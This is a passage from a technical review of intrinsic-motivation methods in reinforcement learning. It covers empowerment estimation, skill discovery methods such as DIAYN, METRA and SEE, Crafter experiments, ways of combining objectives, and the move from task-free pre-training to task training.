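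| Task | Sets of recordings | Sets where the bonus helped |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube with an arm | 2 | 2 |
| Walking through a maze | 3 | 2 |
| Crossing a maze with teleporters | 2 | 1 |
| Pushing a ball to a goal | 2 | 0 |

Adding the bonus to random network distillation also improved on that method alone in the cube task and both mazes. These gains are useful, but the researchers chose the best of three bonus weights for each combination, which favours the bonus over the plain agent. The ball task gave the most puzzling result. The map of empowerment around the ball was among the clearest, with high values near the ball, but the bonus did not help the agent push it to a goal.

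The estimates also depend on what the recordings contain. In one set, nearly all the recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling it. When the researchers made the penalty for departing from the recordings ten times stronger, all 50 skills dribbled there, and estimated empowerment at the ball changed from a peak to a low point. An agent that learns its options from recordings can easily miss options that the recordings don't show.

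## Learning skills and seeking states with many options

An agent can find out how much it can control by learning a set of clearly different behaviours and comparing where they lead. *Skill discovery* does this without a task reward. The skills may also help with later tasks, since a robot arm that can already push, pull and lift has less to learn when someone tells it to tidy up.

### Rewarding recognisable behaviour: DIAYN

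Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known by the initials of that title, DIAYN. The designers choose how many skills there should be, and training repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a skill label $z$ at random, with every label equally likely.
2. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ receives the label together with the state, and acts under that label until the episode ends.
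3. A classifier $q(z\mid s)$ learns to guess the label from each state the agent visits.
4. The agent receives a reward that rises with the probability the classifier gives to the correct label:

$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)$$

With four skills, $p(z)$ is 1/4. The reward is 2 bits if the classifier is certain of the correct label, 1 bit if it gives that label a probability of 1/2, and 0 if it gives it a probability of 1/4, which is no better than guessing. At first all four skills look alike. But if the arm happens to drift left slightly more often under label 3, the classifier learns this, and going left under label 3 then earns a reward, so accidental differences grow into separate behaviours.

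The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and states, for the same reason that guessing actions from outcomes gives a lower bound on empowerment. The classifier takes states as input because actions can differ without any visible effect, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. This should push the skills farther apart, because a random skill that stayed close to another would sometimes enter states the other visits, making the two harder for the classifier to distinguish.

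In simulation, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. The researchers then introduced a task reward, picked the skill that already scored best and trained it further. It improved faster than a policy trained from scratch, on these two bodies and on a one-legged hopper. The researchers didn't count the pre-training steps in this comparison, assuming that pre-training uses negligible resources or that many tasks will reuse it.

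### Making skills cover distance

With four skills, DIAYN's reward cannot exceed 2 bits per step. The arm could reach that limit by holding its gripper at four heights a millimetre apart, as long as the classifier could distinguish them. Pushing a cup to the four corners of the table would earn no more reward and be harder to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and relied on the random actions to counter it. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that such methods still tend to learn simple, static behaviours, because mutual information depends on whether outcomes differ and not on how far apart they are.

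METRA measures distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This works better for camera pictures than comparing pixels. Switching on a lamp changes almost every pixel but takes one step, while pushing a cup across the table changes few pixels and takes many steps. A network φ places every state on a map, on which states one step apart may be at most one unit apart. Each skill $z$ is a direction on the map, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

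$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z,\qquad \|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1$$

Suppose the map showed the cup's position, with one unit per push. Under the skill "right", a push to the right earns 1, a push to the left earns −1, and the other two earn 0. Ten pushes to the right earn 10, while pushing the cup back and forth earns about 0. Without the limit on neighbouring states, the network could raise the reward just by scaling up the map. With the limit, the map's few dimensions represent whatever takes longest to change, such as a robot's location, rather than the pose of its legs.

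Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around from camera images alone for a four-legged body and a humanoid, though the researchers coloured the floor so that the images revealed the robot's location. Methods that only explored mostly produced chaotic movement, since a body with many joints always has another untried pose. METRA's map also lets an agent reach a goal without further training, by choosing the skill that points from the current state towards the goal.

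Distances on the map are the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states can depend on the direction. The arm can push a cup off the table in one step but may never get it back. Because the push takes one step, METRA can place the states before and after it at most one unit apart, so it gives little weight to a large, irreversible change.

METRA looked like a break with mutual information, but Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, showed that its map training approximates a familiar bound:

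$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z'}\big]\le I(S,S';Z)$$

The first term is large when movement on the map matches the skill in use. The second term subtracts credit for movement that would also match randomly drawn skills $z'$. METRA's policy receives only the first term as its reward.

Zheng and colleagues used this to build a simpler method, *contrastive successor features*. It trains the map on the whole expression and the policy on the first term. The successor features predict the agent's total future movement on the map. Multiplying them by $z$ gives the expected reward for any skill, so one network works for all the skills. The method performed about as well as METRA on six simulated tasks.

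When the researchers put the second term back into the policy's reward, the ant failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the difference $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ with a general network. Leaving out the second term and using the difference seem to matter more for spreading skills out than the choice between mutual information and distance. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* gives some theoretical support for the map by proving that the method can recover the environment's true features, up to a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

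### What a set of skills prepares an agent for

The simplest way to use a set of skills is to try each one on a new task and keep the best. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that this method cannot give the best result for every reward, however many skills the agent learns.

A policy can be described by the share of its time that it spends in each state. The achievable distributions form a many-sided solid. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy lies at a corner of this solid, and every corner is optimal for some such reward. Skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is optimal for some reward. But under a mild technical condition, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and adding more skill labels would only produce duplicates. The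 number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 5 actions and 10 states, that means at most 10 distinct skills for up to 9.8 million corners.

Their more encouraging result concerns the average of the skills, which the agent follows if it picks a skill at random:

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\|\rho)\Big]=\max_{p(z)}I(S;Z)$$

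Here ρ is the distribution of states under the agent's initial policy. An opponent chooses the reward $r$ that is worst for the agent, and the agent adapts by moving to a new distribution $\rho^*$. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses compared with the best distribution $\rho^+$, plus the size of the change, measured by the KL divergence. The initial policy that minimises this worst-case loss is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information.

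For example, suppose an agent can settle in any of three rooms. Mutual information is highest with one skill per room, so the average policy spends a third of its time in each. Switching from that average to a single room requires a change of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, whichever room holds the reward. If the agent had started with 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the largest change, to one of the less visited rooms, would be 3.32 bits.

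The guarantee covers the worst-case reward rather than a typical one. It also assumes that the agent can directly adjust what share of its time it spends in each state. A real agent adjusts the weights of a network and must explore to learn how this changes the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that skill discovery will provide a good starting point, but it doesn't show how much practice this will save.

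*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* concludes from this work that, if the main benefit is a good starting point, the agent may not need labelled skills. It could instead pre-train a single policy that seeks states of high empowerment.

Seeking states with many options is a different aim from learning many skills. Most skill-discovery methods start every episode from the same or nearly the same state. If the cup always starts in a corner, the arm learns behaviours that it can distinguish when starting there, but its reward does not measure whether the middle of the table would be a better starting point. The arm increases its effective empowerment without seeking potential empowerment.

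### SEE: using skills to find good places to start

SEE, which Ji and colleagues published in October 2026, combines the two aims. The name stands for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". A *skill policy* tests how many distinguishable things the agent can do from a state, and a *potential policy* moves towards states where the answer is high. Training repeats these steps:

1. The potential policy acts for the first part of the episode, which lasts 100 steps in the experiments. Call the state it reaches $s_0$.
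2. The algorithm draws a random skill $z$, and the skill policy follows it from $s_0$ until the episode ends.
3. A classifier learns to recognise $z$ from $s_0$ and a state $s_+$ at a random later time. Its score for a skill is $f(s_0,s_+,z)=z^{\top}(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0))/\tau$, where τ is a constant, so it uses the same difference on a map as contrastive successor features.
4. The skill policy trains on a reward for reaching states $s'$ that reveal which skill is in use:

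$$r=f(s_0,s',z)-\lambda\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(s_0,s',z_j)}$$

5. A value network learns to predict the discounted sum of these rewards. Averaging its predictions over eight random skills gives an estimate of the state's empowerment.
6. The potential policy trains with that estimate as its reward.

In step 4, the sum covers the skill in use and 1,023 random ones. SEE draws skills from a continuous range, but eight separate skills can illustrate the idea. If all eight lead to different outcomes from one state, the estimate there is 3 bits. If they lead to only two distinguishable outcomes from another state, with four skills leading to each, the estimate is 1 bit. The potential policy therefore learns to prefer the first state.

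The two-stage episode lets the agent learn skills in the states it reaches. Learning them from every possible state would take far too long, and skills learned only at the starting state would tell the agent little about other states.

When λ is 0, the reward encourages wide-ranging skills but does not measure information. When λ is 1, the reward gives a lower bound on empowerment, provided that the classifier and the value network are accurate. SEE keeps λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raises it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and leaves it there.

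### Ants, balls and blocks

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on a simulated four-legged ant in a closed arena with a ball, and on a gripper with three blocks. In each case they chose the classifier's input variables, which determined what kinds of control counted.

| Test | Control that counts | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers describing the ant and ball | Centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
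| Ant with ball | Position of the ball | Next to the ball | Kick or dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper | Positions of the three blocks | Close behind the blocks | Knock them in different directions |

The first two tests used the same body and arena but different starting positions. In the second, the ball started at the centre and the ant started most of the way there, so the difference in behaviour can't be attributed to the choice of variables alone.

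Ji and colleagues also trained two earlier methods that seek potential empowerment, VIM and LatentGCE. Both consider sequences of actions fixed in advance, whereas SEE's skills can react. In the first test, the ant barely moved with either method. With LatentGCE, the ant sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where it should have less control over the ball. Complete code for these methods was not public, so the researchers wrote their own versions, which makes the failures somewhat less conclusive.

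SEE did worse without some of its parts. When the agent learned its skills only from the starting position, the potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena or the blocks. When a general network replaced the difference on the map, skills moved the ball into 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the full method. In the first ant test, the general network produced a higher empowerment estimate even though the agent moved less. This is the problem of tiny differences again, and it shows that a rising empowerment estimate doesn't prove useful control.

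### Crafter

The most ambitious test used Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. Hafner (2021) designed it to cover many abilities in one game and described it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Every episode has a new random map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the surrounding 9 by 7 cells and has 17 actions, including moving, sleeping, placing objects and making tools. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the player loses health when any reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland, especially at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves.

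The game records 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. To mine a diamond, for example, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. Building the furnace requires stone, which the player mines with a wooden pickaxe. In Hafner's tests, human experts averaged a return of 14.3, roughly the number of achievements per episode. DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, reached 9.0 after a million steps with the game's task reward. Plan2Explore, with no task reward, had a return of 2.1, the same as random actions.

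Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter from *Craftax* (2024), which gave their agent 1,345 numbers describing the scene instead of a picture. After about a billion steps, SEE consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any task reward. They reported about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method with the same amount of training.

That method is C-TeC, from Mohamed, Ji and colleagues' *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026). C-TeC learns a map that places each state and action close to the states that usually follow, and rewards the agent when a later state is far away on that map. It therefore favours situations whose future is hard to predict from the present. SEE differs in favouring those where the future depends on which skill the agent chooses. In Craftax-Classic, C-TeC outperformed random network distillation and prediction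 error with a learned description.

In one of SEE's episodes, the potential policy gathered wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. The researchers then copied the game at that point and ran different skills from it. These included making a pickaxe, planting a sapling, building a furnace, defeating an enemy and sleeping. The algorithm is meant to divide the work like this, with one policy building up options and the other using them. Gathering resources in this way is also a safety concern.

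The agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as one would expect from agents that seek empowerment. But a separate agent rewarded only for staying alive learned no complex crafting, so survival alone does not explain SEE's behaviour. Early in training, SEE's agents also enclosed themselves at night with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. They show selected examples and do not report how often this happened or whether the walls kept zombies out. Hafner had already seen agents build houses when trained on the game's own reward, so shelter-building is not unique to empowerment.

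The lead over C-TeC is less clear than the totals suggest. To train the classifier, SEE repeatedly copied the game at $s_0$ and ran extra skills from there. The official count leaves out these extra steps, so a billion counted steps meant about 1.9 billion simulated ones. A physical robot couldn't copy its surroundings this way. Agents trained with λ at 0 throughout also unlocked more than nine achievements, even though the reward then no longer measured empowerment, while those trained with λ at 1 throughout unlocked far fewer. Much of the score therefore came from the exploratory form of the reward. Ji and colleagues did not give the agents a task afterwards, so the experiment does not test whether they would learn one faster.

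The most important design choice was to count only control over the inventory. The policies received the whole scene as input, but the classifier received only 12 numbers, for the game's six materials and six tools. Obtaining each of the 12 is an achievement, and four other achievements involve placing something that the player has collected or made from collected materials. This choice therefore directed the agent towards most of what the achievement count measures, even though the agent was never rewarded for an achievement. The walls of plants and tables may also partly result from this choice, since placing them changes the inventory. Surviving enemies is better evidence for the general idea, because health was not among the 12 numbers. A fairer comparison would base a curiosity reward on the same 12 numbers and use the same total number of simulated steps.

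## Combining the objectives and adding task goals

SEE's agents learned to make tools without receiving a task. To complete the proposal, engineers have to decide how to weigh the base objectives against one another and what the agent should keep when it receives a task.

### How the objectives compensate for one another

A curiosity reward fades once the arm has mastered the blocks, so the arm moves on, possibly to the random disc. Learning progress gives no reward for the disc, but also none for anything already mastered, including a tool the arm will need later. Empowerment keeps rewarding the arm for having tools within reach and staying in working order, but gives the arm no reason to leave a place it already controls.

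Designers can combine two rewards by adding or multiplying them. Suppose the arm's three activities have the following values:

| Activity | Learning progress (LP) | Empowerment (E) | 10 × LP + E | 20 × LP + E | LP × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block (mastered) | 0 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flipping the disc (random) | 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling the drawer (learnable) | 0.10 | 0.5 bits | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

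The arm keeps pushing the block when learning progress has a weight of 10, but switches to the drawer at a weight of 20. The product is higher for the drawer whatever the weight, because it is zero unless the arm is both learning and in control. But the product would also be close to zero for a drawer the arm has hardly touched, if the arm's model does not yet predict that the arm can control it.

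Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested sums and products of empowerment and information gain. Their grid contained lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which the agent slipped at random. In runs of 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain alone discovered the most states, but it often slid from the ice into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment alone stayed where it started and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

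The benefit was smaller in a second agent, built on DreamerV3, which had to learn its own description of the grid from images. Its information-gain reward was the KL divergence between the code the model predicted and the code it formed after receiving the image. In worlds where walls moved at random, the agent fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. An example from Belikov suggests why. Each throw of a fair die provides 2.58 bits about how the die has landed, however well the agent already understands dice. The reward therefore measures information about the current state rather than improvement in the model.

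Mantiuk and colleagues then put the pre-trained DreamerV3 agents in new grids with a task reward and no intrinsic reward. Agents pre-trained with information gain did better in predictable grids, and those pre-trained with empowerment did better in random ones. Combining the two generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

Adding more terms does not always help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) offers four ways to combine several intrinsic rewards and applies them to both pre-training and ordinary training. But *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) suggests that a separate novelty term is redundant if learning progress continues, because a model can keep improving only if it keeps encountering something new. This hypothesis depends on an accurate measure of progress, which is hard to obtain.

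### Never Give Up: novelty on two time scales

Most novelty rewards disappear as places become familiar, even if the agent has to pass through those places to reach somewhere new. For instance, a robot exploring a building may have to cross the same hallway every day to get to an unexplored room. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dealt with this by multiplying novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's whole lifetime:

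$$r^{i}_t=r^{\text{episodic}}_t\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},5\},\qquad r^{\text{episodic}}_t\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(x_t)}},\qquad \alpha_t=1+\frac{e_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $n(x_t)$ is the number of visits to similar states in the current episode, and $e_t$ is the error from random network distillation, with running average μ and standard deviation σ. If an episode lasts a day, the agent earns about 1 on its first visit to the hallway and 0.5 on its fourth. If the error in an unfamiliar room is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the agent earns 3 on its first visit. Since the second factor never falls below 1, the agent earns 1 again for the hallway the next morning.

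Both factors measure novelty, so this method does not combine curiosity with empowerment. The agent's control over its environment affects the method only through how the agent represents states. This representation follows Pathak and colleagues' method, so it tends to leave out changes the agent did not cause.

A reward that never fades could distort the agent's final behaviour. Never Give Up therefore trained a family of policies in a single network, each with the reward $r^e_t+\beta_i r^i_t$, where $r^e_t$ is the task reward. The network takes the weight $\beta_i$ as an input. The policy with a weight of zero is trained to maximise only the task reward, but it still benefits from what the network learned with the other weights. This agent was the first to score in the game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-made features. The task reward was present from the start, so this method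 is an alternative to the proposed order of training, in which task goals come later.

### Empowerment gain

*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) combined curiosity and control more closely. The agent receives a reward when it improves its own estimator of empowerment, so it explores to find out what it can control rather than seeking new observations or high control for their own sake.

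In principle, rewarding empowerment gain avoids two problems. An arm rewarded for empowerment itself gets 10 bits for as long as it stays at the useless dial with 1,024 settings. With empowerment gain, the reward should stop once the arm has learned how much control the dial offers. Learning to predict the patch of sunlight on the table would also bring little reward, because it would improve the arm's world model but hardly change its estimate of its own control.

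In small grid worlds, the agent still sought novelty and tried to explore the whole space, but it concentrated on areas where it seemed to have more influence. It avoided random areas and traps that limited its control. These worlds are too simple to show that the method works with camera images, where estimates of empowerment are much less reliable.

*Guiding Exploration Towards Impactful Actions* uses a simpler method, adding an estimate of empowerment to the reward. In the BridgeWalk test environment, this helped the agent avoid falling into unpredictable water.

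### Limiting energy

Belikov's proposal to limit an agent's energy changes the environment instead of the reward. If $e_t$ is the energy at step $t$, the rules are:

$$e_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}(e_t-c(a_t)+\text{food}_t,\,0,\,e_{\max}),\qquad a_{\text{effective}}=m(e_t)\,a_t+\sigma(e_t)\,\epsilon_t$$

Here $c(a_t)$ is the energy the action uses, $\text{food}_t$ is the energy gained from food, and "clip" keeps energy between zero and its maximum. $a_{\text{effective}}$ is the movement the motors actually produce, and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. Belikov suggests setting the strength $m$ to the energy level, with a lower limit, and the noise $\sigma$ to $-\ln(e_t/e_{\max})$, with an upper limit.

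We can work out the effect for an arm with one motor. Suppose that the maximum energy is 1, the actions have a variance of 1, and the sensors add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If neither the minimum strength nor the maximum noise applies, the capacity formula for normally distributed noise gives:

| Energy | Strength | Motor noise | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 3.33 bits |
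| 90% | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.65 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 bits |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.30 | less than 0.01 bits |

The arm loses a fifth of its empowerment when it uses the first tenth of its energy, so it has a strong reason to recharge early. Recharging may not get it away from the dial, though, because if the dial is next to the charger, the arm can use both indefinitely. Energy limits would probably work best alongside learning progress, which gives the arm a reason to try something else once it has recharged.

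Belikov suggests that other agents could have a similar effect by competing for resources or making a favourite toy unpredictable. This would fail if the agents divided the territory and each kept a toy to itself. The proposed experiment would record how long agents spend on toys and at what energy level they go looking for food. It would also include a version in which low energy does not weaken the motors, to check whether the agents chase prey for some other reason.

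### What the agent keeps when a task arrives

After the arm's task-free training, engineers can give it a task, such as tidying the room. How they do this depends on which parts of the agent they reuse.

| Method | What the agent keeps | What the task adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Policy | Further training with the task reward |
| Fresh task heads | World model | Networks that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions |
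| Planning | World model | A way to score predicted outcomes |
| Skills as actions | Skill policies | A higher-level policy that chooses among them |
| Goal conditioning | Policy that takes a goal as input | A goal |

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. Training starts with the policy that explored the room and gradually adjusts its behaviour towards tidying. This works best if exploration already resembles the task. Keeping the world model requires fewer assumptions, since blocks slide the same way whatever the arm is trying to achieve.

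Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, tested which parts are worth keeping. They used simulations of a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm, with four tasks for each. Their agent was based on DreamerV2, and their procedure was roughly as follows:

```
PRE-TRAINING, up to 2,000,000 frames
    act with the actor and store the results
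    every 10 frames:
        train the world model on stored experience
        train actor and critic in imagination on the intrinsic reward

HANDOVER, once for each task
    copy the pre-trained world model
    create a new critic and a new reward predictor
    if the task gives frequent rewards: copy the pre-trained actor
    otherwise: create a new actor

TASK TRAINING, 100,000 frames
    choose each action by planning in the world model
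    act and store the results, including the task reward
    every 10 frames:
        train the world model and the reward predictor
        train actor and critic in imagination on the task reward
```

Keeping the pre-trained world model helped most. Keeping the critic, which estimates future reward, consistently made performance worse. Keeping the actor helped the walker slightly and the four-legged robot a great deal, but it worsened the performance of the arm, which received a reward only near its target. Shrinking the rewarded area increased this effect. The researchers believe that the actor explored by moving the arm far from its starting position, while the targets were usually closer.

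*Planning* uses the model to choose an action at each step. In Rajeswar and colleagues' version, the planner generates several hundred sequences of five actions, some of them proposed by the actor. It adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence and uses the critic to estimate the rewards that would follow. It then generates new sequences similar to the best 64, repeats this 12 times and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. Planning improved the average performance of all three simulated bodies. It can respond to a new reward immediately, but it requires computation at every step, and the model's accuracy limits how well it works.

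With *skills as actions*, a higher-level policy decides which skill to run and for how long. If tidying takes 120 motor commands and each skill lasts ten steps, the higher-level policy makes only 12 decisions. But it can't do anything the skills don't cover. If every skill slams the drawer, no sequence of them will close it gently. Rajeswar and colleagues instead fine-tuned the single best DIAYN skill, as Eysenbach and colleagues had done.

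*Goal conditioning* may need no further training, because the engineers can give the policy a description of the tidy room in place of the goals it set for itself. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) pre-trains an agent on a curriculum of self-set goals so that it learns how to adapt, not just how to reach those goals. But during pre-training, the parts that generate and score goals have access to the full state of the environment, which a robot with a camera would not have. Some tasks are also hard to express as a final state. For example, a picture of the tidy room does not show that the arm must avoid dropping the cup on the way.

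Another approach keeps the intrinsic rewards and adds the task as one more motive. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, used language models to turn a spoken request into "missions", each with a weight and a formula for its urgency. The urgency is zero when the mission is complete and higher the further the robot is from completing it. The missions are added to needs that the designers built in, including the motive to explore. If a request is ambiguous, the system asks questions until the user confirms its interpretation. The system produced valid missions and behaviour both in simulation and on a physical robot. But an active motive to explore may compete with the task, so the robot's behaviour still depends on how the motives are weighted.

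### What goes wrong at the handover

When the task reward replaces the curiosity reward, the critic is the part most clearly in error, because it has learned to predict the old reward. Suppose the arm earned 0.5 units of curiosity reward per step near the drawer. With a discount factor of 0.99, its critic would value that position at about 50. If tidying the room is worth 1 point, that estimate is at least 50 times too high, and the arm will keep going to the drawer until training corrects it.

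Rescaling the estimates would not solve this. The critic has learned from curiosity rewards to value unfamiliar places, so it might rank an unfamiliar drawer above the box where the blocks belong. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore discard the critic. They suggest that critics that work for many rewards, such as those based on successor features, could be worth keeping.

The world model can also be a problem if the task depends on something the agent rarely did while exploring. Rajeswar and colleagues found that the more the model's predictions changed during task training, the worse the original model had performed at planning compared with the updated one (a correlation of −0.62). The agent also has to find the task reward before it can learn to predict it. Agents that started task training with a reward predictor did better on the arm's tasks, but gained little on the walker's or the four-legged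 robot's, where rewards were frequent.

*Forgetting* can undo useful preparation. Training on tidying alone may overwrite what the arm knows about retrieving a block from behind the table. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a balance between earning task reward and staying close to the pre-trained policy. One way to write this is

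$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pre-trained policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's reason for staying close is that the agent has little time to practise the task, but the penalty should also slow forgetting. If it is too strong, the arm will keep exploring when it should be tidying. Rajeswar and colleagues started every task from a fresh copy of the pre-trained model. This prevents one task from damaging the preparation for the next, but it also prevents the agent from building on tasks it has already learned.

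### Does the order matter?

Engineers could skip the separate first stage and add an intrinsic bonus while the agent learns its task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as

$$r_t=r^{e}_t+\eta_t\,r^{i}_t$$

where the weight $\eta_t$ can shrink over time. If the bonus persists, it may change which behaviour is best. Suppose tidying earns 1 point and ends the episode, while playing with the drawer earns a bonus of 0.05 per step. Ignoring discounting, the arm would do better to play for 21 steps than to tidy at once. The bonus should therefore fade as the agent learns how its environment works, unless a separate policy ignores it, as in Never Give Up.

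Training with both rewards lets the task direct exploration. A robot arm that has to tidy a room needs to learn about boxes and drawers, but perhaps not about the lamp. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* starts from the hypothesis that empowerment can help an agent find good behaviour early in training on a task.

Training without a task makes more sense when an agent has several tasks to learn. On the benchmark that Rajeswar and colleagues used, pre-training one body and then teaching it four tasks takes 2.4 million frames, an average of 600,000 per task. If an agent with an intrinsic bonus could learn each task equally well in fewer than 600,000 frames, training on each task separately would take fewer frames in total.

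There is little evidence on whether agents should train on these objectives before task goals. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares intrinsic rewards while the agent also learns from the task. It contrasts this with earlier work that pre-trained agents first, but does not test the two approaches against each other.

The closest comparison between keeping and dropping the intrinsic objective after pre-training comes from *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026). Simulated one-legged and two-legged robots first trained on an intrinsic objective, then received a simple reward for moving forward. The paper's new method kept its intrinsic objective in the second stage, while the competing methods replaced theirs with the task reward. Robots trained with the new method learned to hop and run upright, while the others scooted along close to the ground.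 This suggests that dropping the intrinsic objective can be a mistake when the task reward leaves out something important, such as posture. However, the methods also used different intrinsic objectives, which may explain the difference.

A controlled test would use the same agent, intrinsic reward and total amount of experience, and vary only the point at which the task reward begins. It would also need several tasks, because a single task favours the agent that received its reward from the start.

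### Two proposed systems

Belikov and Csaky have each described a larger system that combines these elements. Neither has reported results.

In Belikov's two-level design, the lower level follows its task-free stage by learning to reach goals. It treats outcomes it has already reached as if it had intended them. If the arm knocked a block to the left, it can use the recording as an example of how to move a block left. The world model can supply imagined examples once its predictions are stable. After that, the higher level starts to choose a target $g_t$ in the model's description of the world, and the lower level receives a reward for getting closer:

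$$r^{\text{low}}_t=d(z_t,g_t)-d(z_{t+1},g_t)$$

Here $z_t$ describes the current state and $d$ is a distance. If the distance to the target falls from 5 to 3, the reward is 2. Each target stays in place for several steps and should leave out rapidly changing details that the arm could not control over that period, such as the flicker of a lamp. The higher level learns which targets are reachable, informative and useful for further exploration. Empowerment could then measure how much the higher level's choices control later states, over much longer periods than individual motor commands cover.

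This would address two weaknesses of the separate objectives, since DIAYN does not determine how to order skills and short-term empowerment misses distant consequences. The design ends with an agent that sets its own goals. A person could presumably add a task by supplying the goal instead, but Belikov's experiment is about self-directed development and does not include that step.

Csaky's *Artificial Agency Program* puts learning progress and the costs of obtaining it into one objective:

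$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(r_t-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\lambda_i\,c_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The reward $r_t$ is the improvement in the model's predictions of recent observations. The four costs $c_{i,t}$ are for processing observations, acting, computing and maintaining memory, and each $\lambda_i$ weights one cost. An arm trained on this objective should skip a camera picture if the weighted cost of processing it is greater than the learning progress it brings. Empowerment is not in the formula, but Csaky would measure it separately to test the expected link between learning progress and control.

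The stages in Csaky's plan are stages of research, not periods in the training of one agent:

1. Small artificial worlds, in which researchers can vary what the agent observes and controls, would test the measurements and look for cases where prediction and control come apart.
2. Interactive puzzles similar to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would test when it is worth observing, acting or thinking further.
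3. A pre-trained model that handles images, language and actions would supply perception and a world model, while a small controller chose among those options.

The third stage would start with a large model that has already learned from existing data, rather than with the base objectives. Csaky presents this as a practical starting point. The main test is whether a controller that adjusts its resource use does better than a fixed schedule with the same budget. If it does not, the resources needed to make these decisions probably outweigh the benefit.

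## Does it help with new tasks in a familiar environment?

Researchers have tested simpler forms of the proposal for several years, usually under favourable conditions, where the agent explores an environment without a task and then receives a task reward in the same environment. For the robot arm, the table, blocks and drawer would stay the same, and only the instruction to tidy up would be new. These tests can provide evidence about how fast the agent learns and, if there are several tasks, about its range, but not about its robustness.

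### The 2021 benchmark

Early results were hard to compare because each paper used its own learning algorithm, tasks and amount of training. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set a common procedure, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent acts for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then keeps its networks and trains for 100,000 steps with a task reward. The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

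| Body | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, run, flip |
| Four-legged robot | Stand, walk, run, jump |
| Arm with a three-fingered gripper | Reach one of four positions |

On each task, a method's score is compared with that of an agent trained on that task alone for 2 million steps. A method solves the benchmark if it comes close to 100% of that agent's score.

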